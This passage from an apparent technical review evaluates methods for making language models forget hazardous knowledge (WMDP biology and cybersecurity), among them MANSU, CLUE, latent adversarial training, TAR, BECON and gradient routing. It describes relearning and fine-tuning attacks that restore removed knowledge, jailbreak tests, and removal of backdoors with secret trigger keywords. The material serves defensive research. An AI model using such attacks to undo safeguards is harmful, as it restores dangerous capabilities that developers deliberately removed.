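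Another possible explanation for fact lookup's advantage across question formats is that some choices of components lead to larger edits. To control for this, Guo and colleagues trained masks that set individual weights to zero and compared them at equal numbers of zeroed weights. The output-tracing mask needed far fewer zeroed weights to eliminate correct answers about basketball players in the training format, but only the lookup mask's forgetting carried over to multiple choice. For the smaller sets of athletes, forgetting did not carry over completely with any of the other masks. Edit size therefore does not explain the advantage. These comparisons measured accuracy on prompts and on MMLU, and did not include relearning.

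The positions of the zeroed weights partly support the theory about extraction. With about six million weights zeroed on CounterFact, attribution patching had removed 0.60% of the weights in the extraction heads and 0.12% of those in the lookup layers. Causal tracing had removed similar shares from each component, with 0.11% in the extraction heads, 0.13% in the lookup layers and 0.15% in the extraction MLP layers.

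### MANSU and the size of an update

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) also restricts unlearning to selected MLP layers, but aims to make it survive quantization, the compression that developers commonly apply before deploying a model. At 4 bits, the model stores each weight as one of 16 levels, so rounding can cancel a small change. After gradient ascent on all of Llama-3.1-8B, the typical weight had moved by about 0.0000012, while the narrowest gap between levels is about 0.00084. The paper's method, MANSU (Mechanistic-Aligned Null-Space Unlearning), makes larger changes in fewer places and has three phases.

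The first is attribution. Each pathway from a component *u* to a component *v* gets a score, which *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* defines, in slightly different notation, as a product of two quantities:

$$s_e = D_u \, \bar g_v$$

Here $D_u$ is the difference in *u*'s output between a prompt with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. The derivative $\bar g_v$ measures how strongly the model's final output responds to a change in *v*'s input, averaged over blends of the two prompts. Sadhu and colleagues compute the scores on 50 forget questions, add up the scores of the pathways entering each MLP layer, and select the five layers with the highest totals. For biology questions in Llama-3.1-8B, these are layers 14, 19, 29, 30 and 31, which contain about 11% of the model's weights.

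This is output tracing by Guo and colleagues' definition, the kind of localisation that did worst in their tests. The five layers include the model's last three, and none lies between layers 2 and 8, where probing had located the lookup of sports facts in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Biology knowledge may be stored elsewhere, but the earlier results give some reason to suspect that MANSU edits the components that extract answers more than the components the answers come from. Sadhu and colleagues do not address this, and they wrongly cite *Mechanistic Unlearning* as a negative result on localisation.

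In the second phase, MANSU freezes everything outside the five layers and masks updates that would hurt retained knowledge. It estimates the importance of each weight from the retain data:

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

A large importance value means that a small change to the weight would noticeably alter predictions the model should keep, so MANSU sets that weight's update to zero. It trains the remaining weights by gradient ascent on the forget set, with a penalty for diverging from the original model's predictions on retained questions. The main text sets the cut-off at the 99th percentile of importance, which protects 1% of the weights. The appendix gives a cut-off of a tenth of the average importance, which would probably protect many more.

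The third phase imposes a minimum update size. If training has moved a weight by less than a floor $\delta_i$, MANSU extends the move to that length in the same direction:

$$\Delta\theta_i \leftarrow \delta_i \,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta\theta_i) \quad \text{whenever } 0 < |\Delta\theta_i| < \delta_i$$

With the listed settings, most of the distance comes from this last phase. Training takes at most 30 steps at a learning rate of one millionth, so it would typically move a weight by no more than 0.00003, while the floor is 0.00084. One passage in the appendix describes a different rule that resets small changes to zero, but with these settings that rule would undo nearly all of the training.

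The theory in the same paper shows why such large moves are risky. If the loss on retained data may rise by at most ε, and only the weights in a set *C* change, then the size of each change obeys

$$|\Delta\theta_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{|C|\,\bar F_C}}$$

where |*C*| is the number of weights in the set and $\bar F_C$ their average importance. Fewer weights can each move further. Sadhu and colleagues estimate that about 3.2% of the weights end up changed, which raises the limit by a factor of 5.6. With their other values, it comes to about 0.000012, roughly a seventieth of the floor. The final changes are therefore much larger than the bound allows, and only testing can show whether the model has kept its other knowledge.

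### What MANSU achieved

The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B on the WMDP biology questions. The retain split is a set of questions from the same benchmark that the model should still answer.

| | Forget questions | Forget questions after 4-bit quantization | Retain split | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.763 | not reported | 0.763 | 0.603 |
| MANSU | 0.430 | 0.390 | 0.523 | 0.573 |
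| MANSU on five random MLP layers | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.470 |
| NPO on the whole model | 0.443 | 0.423 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| Gradient ascent on the whole model | 0.260 | 0.310 | 0.260 | 0.235 |

MANSU forgot more with the attributed layers than with random ones, and least with the five lowest-scoring layers, which left accuracy at 0.551. Location therefore made some difference, though the random comparison used only one draw. But NPO, which uses no localisation, came within about a point of MANSU on forgetting before quantization and on MMLU. MANSU's accuracy of 0.430 is also far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, so about a third of the original above-chance accuracy remained before any attack. The fall in the retain split shows that the forgetting was not very selective. On a second model, Qwen-3-8B, accuracy on the biology questions fell only from 0.803 to 0.617.

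The MMLU score of 0.573 may be unreliable. It is 0.030 below the original model's score, but two tables in the appendix list the drop for the same configuration as 0.115. Every nearby configuration, with a different number of layers or a different floor, scored between 0.441 and 0.501.

In Sadhu and colleagues' table, gradient ascent moved weights by far less than the gap between quantization levels, yet quantization raised accuracy only from 0.260 to 0.310. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of their argument that rounding erases small updates, because accuracy should then have returned to near 0.763. A likely reason is that some of the billions of tiny changes move a weight across a rounding boundary, and together these preserve much of the effect. MANSU's further fall from 0.430 to 0.390 may partly reflect ordinary damage from compression, but there is no quantized score for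 the original model to check this against.

Neither the main text nor the appendices include a relearning test. Surviving quantization is much easier than surviving fine-tuning, because rounding isn't directed at recovering the lost answers, as an attacker's gradients are. The floor wouldn't be much of an obstacle to an attacker, since fine-tuning with the same kind of optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0001 could move a weight that far in about nine steps.

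### Circuit Attribution Divergence

To support the claim that MANSU dismantles a circuit, Sadhu and colleagues introduce a measure called Circuit Attribution Divergence (CAD). They compute the attribution scores again after unlearning and compare them with the old ones over the edges *E* of the original circuit:

$$\text{CAD} = \frac{\sum_{e \in E} |s_e(\theta) - s_e(\theta')|}{\sum_{e \in E} |s_e(\theta)|}$$

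Here θ is the original model and θ′ is the unlearned one. CAD is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if every score falls to zero. On the biology questions, MANSU had a CAD of 1.143, and the version with random layers had 0.743.

A value near 0 means that the original pathways still influence the answer about as much as before, so any forgetting must be shallow or come from somewhere else. LUNAR, a method that redirects activations by training one matrix outside the measured circuit, scored 0.041. It also caused little forgetting, leaving accuracy at 0.621.

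High CAD values are much harder to interpret. Suppose a circuit has two edges with scores of 3 and 1. If both fall to 0, CAD is (3 + 1)/4 = 1, but it is also 1 if both double to 6 and 2, which would mean the circuit matters more. General damage to the model can also raise CAD. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, had a CAD of 1.433, higher than MANSU's, but its MMLU score had collapsed to 0.295. Sadhu and colleagues therefore pair CAD with the average shift in activations outside the circuit, which was 0.138 for MANSU and 0.870 for SimNPO. A high CAD with a small shift outside the circuit suggests a local change.

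Even that combination cannot distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing it. The attribution score includes the derivative of the final output, which depends on every later layer. If a late layer stops passing on the circuit's result, the derivative drops, the scores of earlier pathways fall, and CAD rises, even though the earlier layers still compute the answer. Sadhu and colleagues expect a model that refuses every question to have a CAD near 0, but if its output no longer responds to the circuit, the formula gives a value near 1. CAD also covers only the original edges, so it cannot detect another route to the same knowledge. Sadhu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that a model with an intact circuit would be fragile under fine-tuning, but a high CAD does not show that a model would resist fine-tuning.

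### Components that serve both sets

Locating a fact perfectly would not help much if the same components also support knowledge the model should keep. *CLUE* treats this as a logic problem. It extracts a forget circuit and a retain circuit, identifies the AND and OR gates in each, and represents each node as a variable that is 1 if the node should stay and 0 if it should change. A satisfiability solver then searches for values that make the forget circuit's output false and the retain circuit's output true.

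For example, suppose the forget circuit works if node A or node B works, and the retain circuit needs both B and C. Disabling the forget circuit requires A = 0 and B = 0, but preserving the retain circuit requires B = 1 and C = 1. So A is a forget node, C is a retain node, and B is a conflict node. Fine-tuning first changes the forget nodes using the forget loss alone, then changes the conflict nodes using the forget and retain losses. The retain nodes stay frozen.

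One test used WMDP cybersecurity questions as the forget set and a sentiment task as the retain set. Only 3.7% of the nodes were forget nodes, which served the unwanted knowledge alone, while 44.2% were in conflict. The resulting edit changed 58% of the model's parameters. It lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 55.5% to 26.7% and preserved performance on the sentiment task, but average accuracy on unrelated tasks fell from 62.4% to 38.8%. The other methods compared did more damage, some slightly and some much more.

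Separating the nodes seems to protect the kept task more than it improves forgetting. When the second stage could change every weight instead of only the conflict nodes, accuracy on the sentiment task fell by 26 points and forgetting barely changed. These scores were measured before an attack. After unlearning, the share of conflict nodes fell to 28.0%, which the *CLUE* paper interprets as the two circuits becoming more separate. That might make later edits cleaner, but it does not by itself show that the forgotten knowledge is harder to relearn.

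How well an edit works also depends on the facts chosen for it. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* proposes a score for this, Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty. It begins with trial unlearning runs that identify samples whose loss rises easily and samples whose loss stays low, and extracts a reference circuit from each group. A new sample's circuit has a similarity $s_E$ to the easy reference and $s_H$ to the hard one, and its difficulty is

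$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

A sample with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard one scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, which makes it fairly easy. Building the reference circuits requires trial runs, but scoring another sample does not.

The test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented author profiles, and four unlearning methods. On a scale where higher means better forgetting, the methods averaged 57.8 on the standard forget set, 61.1 on samples scored as easy and 43.7 on samples scored as hard. Sample length did not explain the difference. Since the facts are invented and the test included no relearning attack, the score may not predict which pretrained facts would come back.

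It still matters when comparing locations, because a method can look better if its facts are easier. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem within each task by giving every method the same athletes, but it remains across tasks. Their lookup layers for sports are early MLP layers, the region easy samples mostly rely on, so sports facts may favour editing at the lookup stage.

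## Forgetting by training against a simulated attacker

A developer who edits chosen components has to find the right ones first, but in the relearning test on athletes, editing the lookup layers did little better than training the whole model. Developers can instead change the training procedure, which doesn't require locating the knowledge. At each step, an optimiser simulates an attacker by finding a small change that brings the forgotten answer back. The developer then trains the weights so that this change no longer restores the answer. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the simulated attacker changes the model's internal activations. In other defences, it changes the weights, as a real relearning attack does.

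### Why location might not matter

With a structured target, the developer must choose a list of components before training begins. If the list misses one route to the answer, an attacker can use that route. Training against a simulated attacker doesn't require a list, because a perturbation at one layer can act through every later component. If one route is closed and another is open, the search for a perturbation will tend to find the open one. The forget loss is then high, and the next weight update acts on whatever carried the answer.

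Training against a simulated attacker should discourage suppression, in which the early layers still compute an answer but the late layers don't pass it on. A small perturbation to the activations may be enough to restore the answer, and training keeps penalising the model until no such perturbation works.

Backdoors provide the clearest support for this argument. A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret keyword appears in the prompt. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to make five such models harmless using only general examples of harmful text. They didn't use the keywords or look for the components responsible. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the harmless of two answers, did little. For one backdoor, it raised the safety score of answers given after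 the keyword from −10.1 to −4.3, while the same training with LAT raised it to 2.5. LAT also helped greatly with the other four.

However, other researchers had planted these backdoors by fine-tuning. Behaviour added that way may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, as was the case with the invented birthdays. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind a behaviour.

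### One step of latent adversarial training

LAT treats the model as two functions. The first, $f_\theta$, turns the text *x* into activations at some layer, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns those activations into predictions. The attacker adds a perturbation δ between them. For unlearning, the training problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} L_{\text{forget}}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

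The forget loss is high when the model gives the forgotten answer a high probability. The attacker raises it by choosing δ, and the developer lowers it by choosing the weights. The bound ε limits the length of δ. One training step goes as follows:

1. Choose the layers to attack. Sheshadri and colleagues generally used four, evenly spaced through the network, with a separate bound for each.
2. Run the model on a passage from the forget set and compute how the loss on the forgotten answer changes with δ.
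3. Move δ in the direction that makes the answer more probable. If δ is now longer than ε, scale it back to length ε.
4. Repeat the search for a few rounds.
5. Hold δ fixed and update the weights to make the answer less probable while the perturbation is in place.
6. Train on retained text without a perturbation, so that the model keeps its other abilities.

For example, if ε = 1 and a step moves δ to (0.9, 1.2), then δ has length 1.5, so the attacker scales it back to (0.6, 0.8). This search method is called projected gradient descent.

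The search adds computation to training, because each round needs another forward and backward pass through part of the model. In an experiment on refusing harmful requests, training that attacked both the input embeddings and the later activations needed about nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, while searching for adversarial text needed more than 6,500 times as many.

If ε is too large, the perturbation could write an answer into the activations of a model that never knew it. Training against such an attack would penalize the model for repeating what the attacker supplied, and would probably damage abilities it should keep. If ε is too small, the search will miss knowledge that is slightly harder to reach. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the bound ε by trying several values, and they report that the dataset, the layers and the perturbation size all influenced the results.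 With this method, the developer no longer has to locate a fact, but still has to choose which layers to attack.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The attacker can have either of two goals. In untargeted LAT, it tries to make the model do badly at the behaviour the developer wants:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here *y* is the desired output. Because the developer doesn't need an example of what could go wrong, this form suits failures that nobody has foreseen. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper et al., 2025) used it to remove backdoors and defend against kinds of attack left out of training. Across image classification, text classification and text generation, this training usually did better than adversarial training on inputs, both on new attacks and on clean data.

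In targeted LAT, the attacker aims for a particular bad output $\tilde y$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big)$$

Targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) uses what the developer knows about the unwanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues compared it with untargeted LAT on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

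In unlearning, an untargeted attacker tries to raise the developer's forget loss, while a targeted attacker tries to restore the forgotten text directly. These goals are the same if the loss depends only on the probability of the forgotten answer. RMU's forget loss instead measures the distance between the activations and a random vector, so an untargeted attacker could raise it by disturbing the activations without recovering any of the forgotten text.

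### Targeted LAT on hazardous knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to two methods for removing the WMDP biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B: RMU and a modified gradient ascent. The modified gradient ascent uses the forget loss $-\log(1-p)$, where *p* is the probability of the forgotten text. The paper omits the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since without it the loss would reward remembering. Unlike the loss in ordinary gradient ascent, this one has a floor. It is already only about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01, so damaging the model further can lower it very little.

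For RMU, the best results came from perturbing the activations immediately before the layer that RMU disrupts. The attacker acted only on forget text.

The relearning attack trained the model on only two examples from the forget set for 20 iterations and kept the highest score from three checkpoints. The results below are averages over three runs. AGIEval is a second test of general ability.

| | MMLU | AGIEval | Biology | Biology after relearning | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity after relearning |
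|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.599 | 0.395 | 0.625 | – | 0.432 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.480 | 0.302 | 0.374 | 0.630 | 0.301 | 0.422 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 0.566 | 0.321 | 0.269 | 0.554 | 0.296 | 0.400 |
| RMU | 0.592 | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.350 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.580 | 0.337 | 0.250 | 0.430 | 0.244 | 0.310 |

The attack trains on only two examples, so hardly any of the recovery can be new learning. Without LAT, the attack completely reversed gradient ascent's unlearning on biology. Accuracy after the attack was lower with LAT than without it in all four comparisons.

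In Sheshadri and colleagues' results, models trained with LAT forgot more, but there is no sign that they relearned more slowly. They started 5.5 points lower in accuracy than models trained without LAT. The relearning attack then raised accuracy by an average of 15.9 points with LAT and 15.7 without it, so the models with LAT finished 5.3 points lower. That lower final score is still useful to a developer. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning because the attack restored a smaller share of the lost accuracy, averaging 59.9% with LAT and 74.7% without it. But the models with LAT had lost more accuracy to begin with, so the same rise restores a smaller share.

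A fairer comparison would start from equal accuracy. The closest case here is gradient ascent on cybersecurity, where the two models started at 0.301 and 0.296 and ended at 0.422 and 0.400. The final difference of 2.2 points is small given three runs and standard errors of about one point on each score. For RMU on biology, the standard errors after the attack are 5.8 and 7.4 points, so the advantage of 7.3 points could easily be chance.

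LAT's effect on general ability was mixed. It lowered RMU's scores by about one point on MMLU and two on AGIEval, but it raised the MMLU score of gradient ascent from 0.480 to 0.566. Some of that improvement may have come from the batches of ordinary instruction data that the LAT version included to keep training stable, if plain gradient ascent did not get the same batches.

### Targeted LAT on Harry Potter

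In a second unlearning experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. The base method, Who's Harry Potter, fine-tunes the model on a version of the books with the distinctive parts replaced by generic text. They first added a term that penalises the original text (the contrastive version in the table), and then added LAT to that. They measured how familiar the model still seemed with the books when they asked in English, in Spanish, with a jailbreak, or after supplying a summary or short extracts.

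| | MMLU | English | Spanish | Jailbreak | With summary | With extracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.463 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| Contrastive version | 0.456 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Contrastive version with LAT | 0.439 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

LAT had the lowest familiarity on every test, and the improvement was largest when the prompt included a summary. It also had the lowest MMLU score. Unlearning without LAT already produced most of the forgetting. Every attack works through the prompt, so the results don't measure robustness to fine-tuning.

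### Latent adversarial unlearning and AGT-AO

Latent adversarial unlearning, which Yuan, Jin and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, applies the same min-max idea to gradient ascent and NPO. An attack stage trains perturbation vectors that recover the forgotten knowledge when added to the activations, and a defence stage then trains the model to forget with those vectors in place. To test unlearned models, the researchers designed an attack that optimises a suffix added to a question. This attack does not change the weights, so resisting it does not show that a model would resist relearning.

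Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, go further by controlling when the attack takes place, because the weights change quickly early in unlearning and an attack then can make training diverge. Their method, AGT-AO, has no attacks in the first pass through the data. After that, it attacks only when the gradient of the unlearning loss is shorter than 0.6 times its length at the end of the first pass. The attacker gets four search steps at a single layer, the tenth in models with seven billion parameters, and can change each activation by only a limited amount.

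AGT-AO also tries to stop forgetting from undoing what the model should keep. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses, it adds the penalty

$$R = \left(\frac{1-\cos(g_f, g_r)}{2}\right)^{\gamma} \quad \text{if } g_f \cdot g_r < 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With γ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the penalty is 1 when the two gradients point in opposite directions and 0.75 when their cosine is −0.5. It is zero when they agree or are at right angles.

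AGT-AO was unusually good at removing hazardous knowledge while preserving a neighbouring subject. On WMDP cybersecurity questions, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 44.0% to 25.3%, compared with 26.4% for a LAT baseline and 28.2% for RMU. The methods differed more on MMLU's computer security questions, where AGT-AO scored 68%, LAT 46% and RMU 45%, compared with 65% for the original model.

The results on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, are harder to interpret as removal. One measure averages four tests of how much forgotten material the model reproduces. AGT-AO scored 0.01 and LAT 0.05, but a model that had never seen those authors scored 0.29. Scores so far below 0.29 suggest active avoidance. In an example from the cybersecurity test, the AGT-AO model declined to answer on the grounds that the question concerned specific system vulnerabilities, so it must have recognised the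 subject.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested AGT-AO on TOFU against 4-bit quantization and against relearning on the forget set. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO regained more than 60% accuracy within 20 relearning steps. Models unlearned with AGT-AO recovered more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU or LAT. This is evidence that adversarial training can slow relearning, but only for freshly taught facts that the attacker also trained on. The researchers did not report relearning on WMDP, or on facts the attacker had not trained on.

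They also removed one part of the method at a time. Without the gradient penalty, the model's general usefulness on TOFU fell from 0.59 to 0.39. Without the latent attack, the reproduction score was 0.94, slightly above the original model's 0.91, so the method no longer produced any unlearning. A simpler baseline, with a closely related forget loss but neither the penalty nor the attack, had a reproduction score of 0.20. The penalty may therefore block almost all forgetting unless the attack counteracts it, and the ablation probably overstates how much a latent attack would add to an ordinary unlearning method.

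Attacks at layer 10 worked best, and attacks in the first few layers or the last ten worked less well, so the results again depend on a location inside the model. The perturbations at layer 10 resembled the model's representations of names from the forget set (cosine similarity above 0.6) but not those of names from the retain set. The attacker may have been reviving the model's knowledge, but a perturbation that resembles the forgotten name could also be supplying that name.

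### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Resistance to activation attacks may not protect a model against fine-tuning, which changes its weights. Weight-space defences address this directly by simulating weight changes during training.

The cheapest uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that looks for weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss. Fan, Jia and colleagues adapted it to unlearning in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025). The attacker's perturbation Δ now applies to the weights:

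$$\min_\theta \; \Big[\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 \le \rho} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\Delta)\Big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Finding the worst Δ exactly would take a lot of computation, so the method takes one step of length ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. It then computes the gradient at the new point and applies it to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation for the forget term.

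The connection to relearning is easiest to see with gradient ascent. Let $L_H$ be the ordinary training loss on the forget text, so that $L_{\text{forget}} = -L_H$. A step that raises the forget loss is then a step of relearning, and the loss at the perturbed weights can be split in two:

$$-L_H(\theta+\Delta) = -L_H(\theta) + \big[L_H(\theta) - L_H(\theta+\Delta)\big]$$

The first part is plain gradient ascent. The bracket measures how much the relearning step helped, so the method makes the model forget and also makes the first step of relearning less effective.

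*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* credits this approach with improving robustness by moving the model to a flat region, where a relearning attack makes slow progress. But the training covers only weights within a distance ρ. An attacker who keeps training will move the weights beyond that distance, where the loss doesn't control what happens.

### Tamper-resistant training

TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), simulates a longer attack. Before each update, it copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the unwanted material for a number of steps. It measures how well the safeguard has survived in the copy, then uses the resulting gradient to update the original weights. Writing $A(\theta)$ for the weights after attack *A*, the objective is essentially

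$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{safeguard}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The average covers a set of simulated attacks, which can differ in data and settings. Of these methods, this one is closest to the real threat, but it takes a lot of compute because every step of the simulated attack needs its own gradient. An exact update would also require differentiating through the whole fine-tuning run. TAR instead applies the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original weights, as if the attack had moved them by a fixed amount. MUDMAN, a later method, combines simulated relearning with limits on which weights an update may change.

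A model can learn to resist the learning rates and attack lengths used in the simulation but remain vulnerable to others, and a real attacker chooses these settings after the developer has finished training.

### BECON

BECON, the method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, tries to make relearning slow by shaping the loss around the released weights. The theory starts from the condition number κ, the ratio between the greatest and least curvature of the loss. When κ is large, the loss resembles a long, narrow valley. Gradient descent has to take small steps to avoid overshooting the steep sides, so it moves slowly along the floor. For a bowl-shaped loss with a standard step size, the weights $\theta_t$ after *t* steps satisfy

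$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2$$

where θ* is the attacker's ideal solution. With κ = 1,000, the right-hand side is still 37% of its starting value after 1,000 steps. This is only an upper limit on the remaining distance, however, and the attacker may do much better. If the loss is steep at the released weights, a few steps can lower it a great deal even when κ is large.

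BECON therefore also tries to place the model on a plateau, where the gradient of the harmful loss is small. It takes one normalised step of relearning of length ρ and penalises the resulting improvement. Apart from some extra weight on the samples that improve most, this penalty is the bracket from sharpness-aware gradient ascent. For a small step, the improvement is approximately

$$L_H(\theta)-L_H(\theta+\Delta) \approx \rho\,\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert$$

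A small gradient could also mean that the model is already close to the attacker's goal. In the theory, the loss the attacker can still remove is at most $\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert^2/(2\sigma_{\min})$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature. For a gradient of length 0.1, this bound is 0.005 if $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, but 5 if $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.001. The loss on a plateau can be far above the attacker's goal only if some direction is very flat, which is one reason to combine a small gradient with a large condition number.

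The full curvature of a language model is impractical to compute, so BECON estimates it by splitting each batch of harmful examples into smaller groups. It raises the squared length of the longest group gradient and lowers that of the shortest. This requires two extra backward passes per step, and the plateau term also needs a gradient at the perturbed weights. The plateau and curvature terms partly conflict, because the plateau term shrinks the harmful gradient while the curvature term lengthens part of it.

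In a test with harmful examples mixed into a customer's fine-tuning data, the model without either term gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. The curvature terms alone lowered this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%. Combining them helped despite the conflict, though the plateau term alone produced most of the reduction.

For unlearning, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* compared NPO with and without BECON under the relearning attacks that had restored much of Zephyr-7B's biology knowledge. After three passes, unlearning effectiveness (1 minus accuracy) was 0.74 with BECON and 0.49 without. After relearning on 60 samples, it was 0.64 with BECON (36% accuracy) and 0.37 without. BECON made a far bigger difference than LAT did in its relearning test, although the base methods and attacks differed. Since the attacker trained on samples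 from the forget set, BECON may have slowed new learning as well as recovery.

### Longer and faster attacks

Another experiment in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* gave the attacker more time. It fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful instructions and measured what percentage of the answers were harmful. The comparison included TAR and RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to the representations of harmful text.

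| Passes through the attack data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

TAR had largely failed after five passes. BECON resisted short attacks well, but after 100 passes it was only a few points better than the others. A higher learning rate had the same effect much faster. Raising it from 0.00001 to 0.0001 took BECON from 1.0% to 47.9%, apparently without extra passes, and at 0.0005 BECON did slightly worse than both alternatives. The paper concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

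One likely reason is that these attacks used AdamW, while the theory assumes plain gradient descent, in which a small gradient means a small step. AdamW rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a plateau slows it much less.

BECON also lowered the model's accuracy on some general benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on the science questions of ARC and from 59.0% to 55.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but barely changed on MMLU, from 45.7% to 45.1%. After fine-tuning on arithmetic problems, the protected model reached 16.0%, compared with 18.2% without the protection. Honest users who download the protected model therefore start with a somewhat weaker model for some tasks.

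These attacks targeted a model's refusal of harmful requests, which may be easier to undo than the removal of biology knowledge. But the main unlearning results cover only three passes and at most 60 samples, and do not include a comparable range of learning rates. In the refusal experiment, testing only five passes at a low learning rate would have made BECON look almost unbreakable.

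## Making a capability separable before removing it

Defences such as BECON can slow an attacker down, but a longer or faster attack still gets through, possibly because ordinary training doesn't confine the unwanted knowledge to particular weights. Every text can update every weight, so neurons that learn virology also learn the rest of biology, and a developer who cuts some of them later will probably remove too much or too little. The many conflict nodes in the *CLUE* experiment are an example of this overlap. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suspect that pruned models relearn a concept so quickly because the right subnetwork is very hard to identify after training. They create the separation during training instead, by controlling which weights learn from which text.

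### Gradient routing

In gradient routing, the model makes its predictions as usual, but a mask blocks some of the gradients that would update its weights. If *a* is an activation and *m* is the mask, the network computes

$$a' = m\,a + (1-m)\,\operatorname{sg}(a)$$

where sg, the stop-gradient operation, passes a value forward but lets no gradient back. The two terms always add up to *a*, so the mask doesn't affect the prediction. With *m* = 1, the text trains the weights behind that activation normally. With *m* = 0, it can't train them through that activation. The developer can set the mask separately for each document, or even for each token.

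Cloud and colleagues use this for unlearning in three steps:

1. Add new neurons with random weights to some of the layers.
2. Train the whole model from scratch. On chosen tokens in the forget text, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain text to repair the damage.

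Cloud and colleagues argue that routing has an advantage over leaving labelled forget text out of training, because labels are usually incomplete and routing can also capture related text that nobody labelled, an effect they call absorption. Once the new neurons have learned useful features from labelled text, they also help to predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the other neurons to learn from. In one test, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token for "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, and the tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento ended up aligned with the same dimension.

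The relearning test of gradient routing used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the data, and the attack fine-tuned the model on 64 of those stories. When only some of the forget stories had labels, gradient routing resisted the attack better than filtering out the labelled stories and retraining. When all of them had labels, filtering was the most robust, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after a correction for the general damage routing had done to the model. The attack undid most of RMU's unlearning. Applying RMU to a model trained with gradient routing worked better than either method alone.

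In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those neurons, they fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text, then attacked it by fine-tuning for 20 steps on two examples from the WMDP biology text.

| | Original loss | Loss after deletion | Loss after repair and attack |
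|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology text | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The deletion alone raised the loss more on ordinary text than on biology. The rise was larger on biology only after the repair, and the difference was modest. The final rise of 0.182 on biology means that the correct next token typically got about 83% of its original probability. The rise was still 0.171 with the 20 routed tokens excluded, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

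### Selective gradient masking

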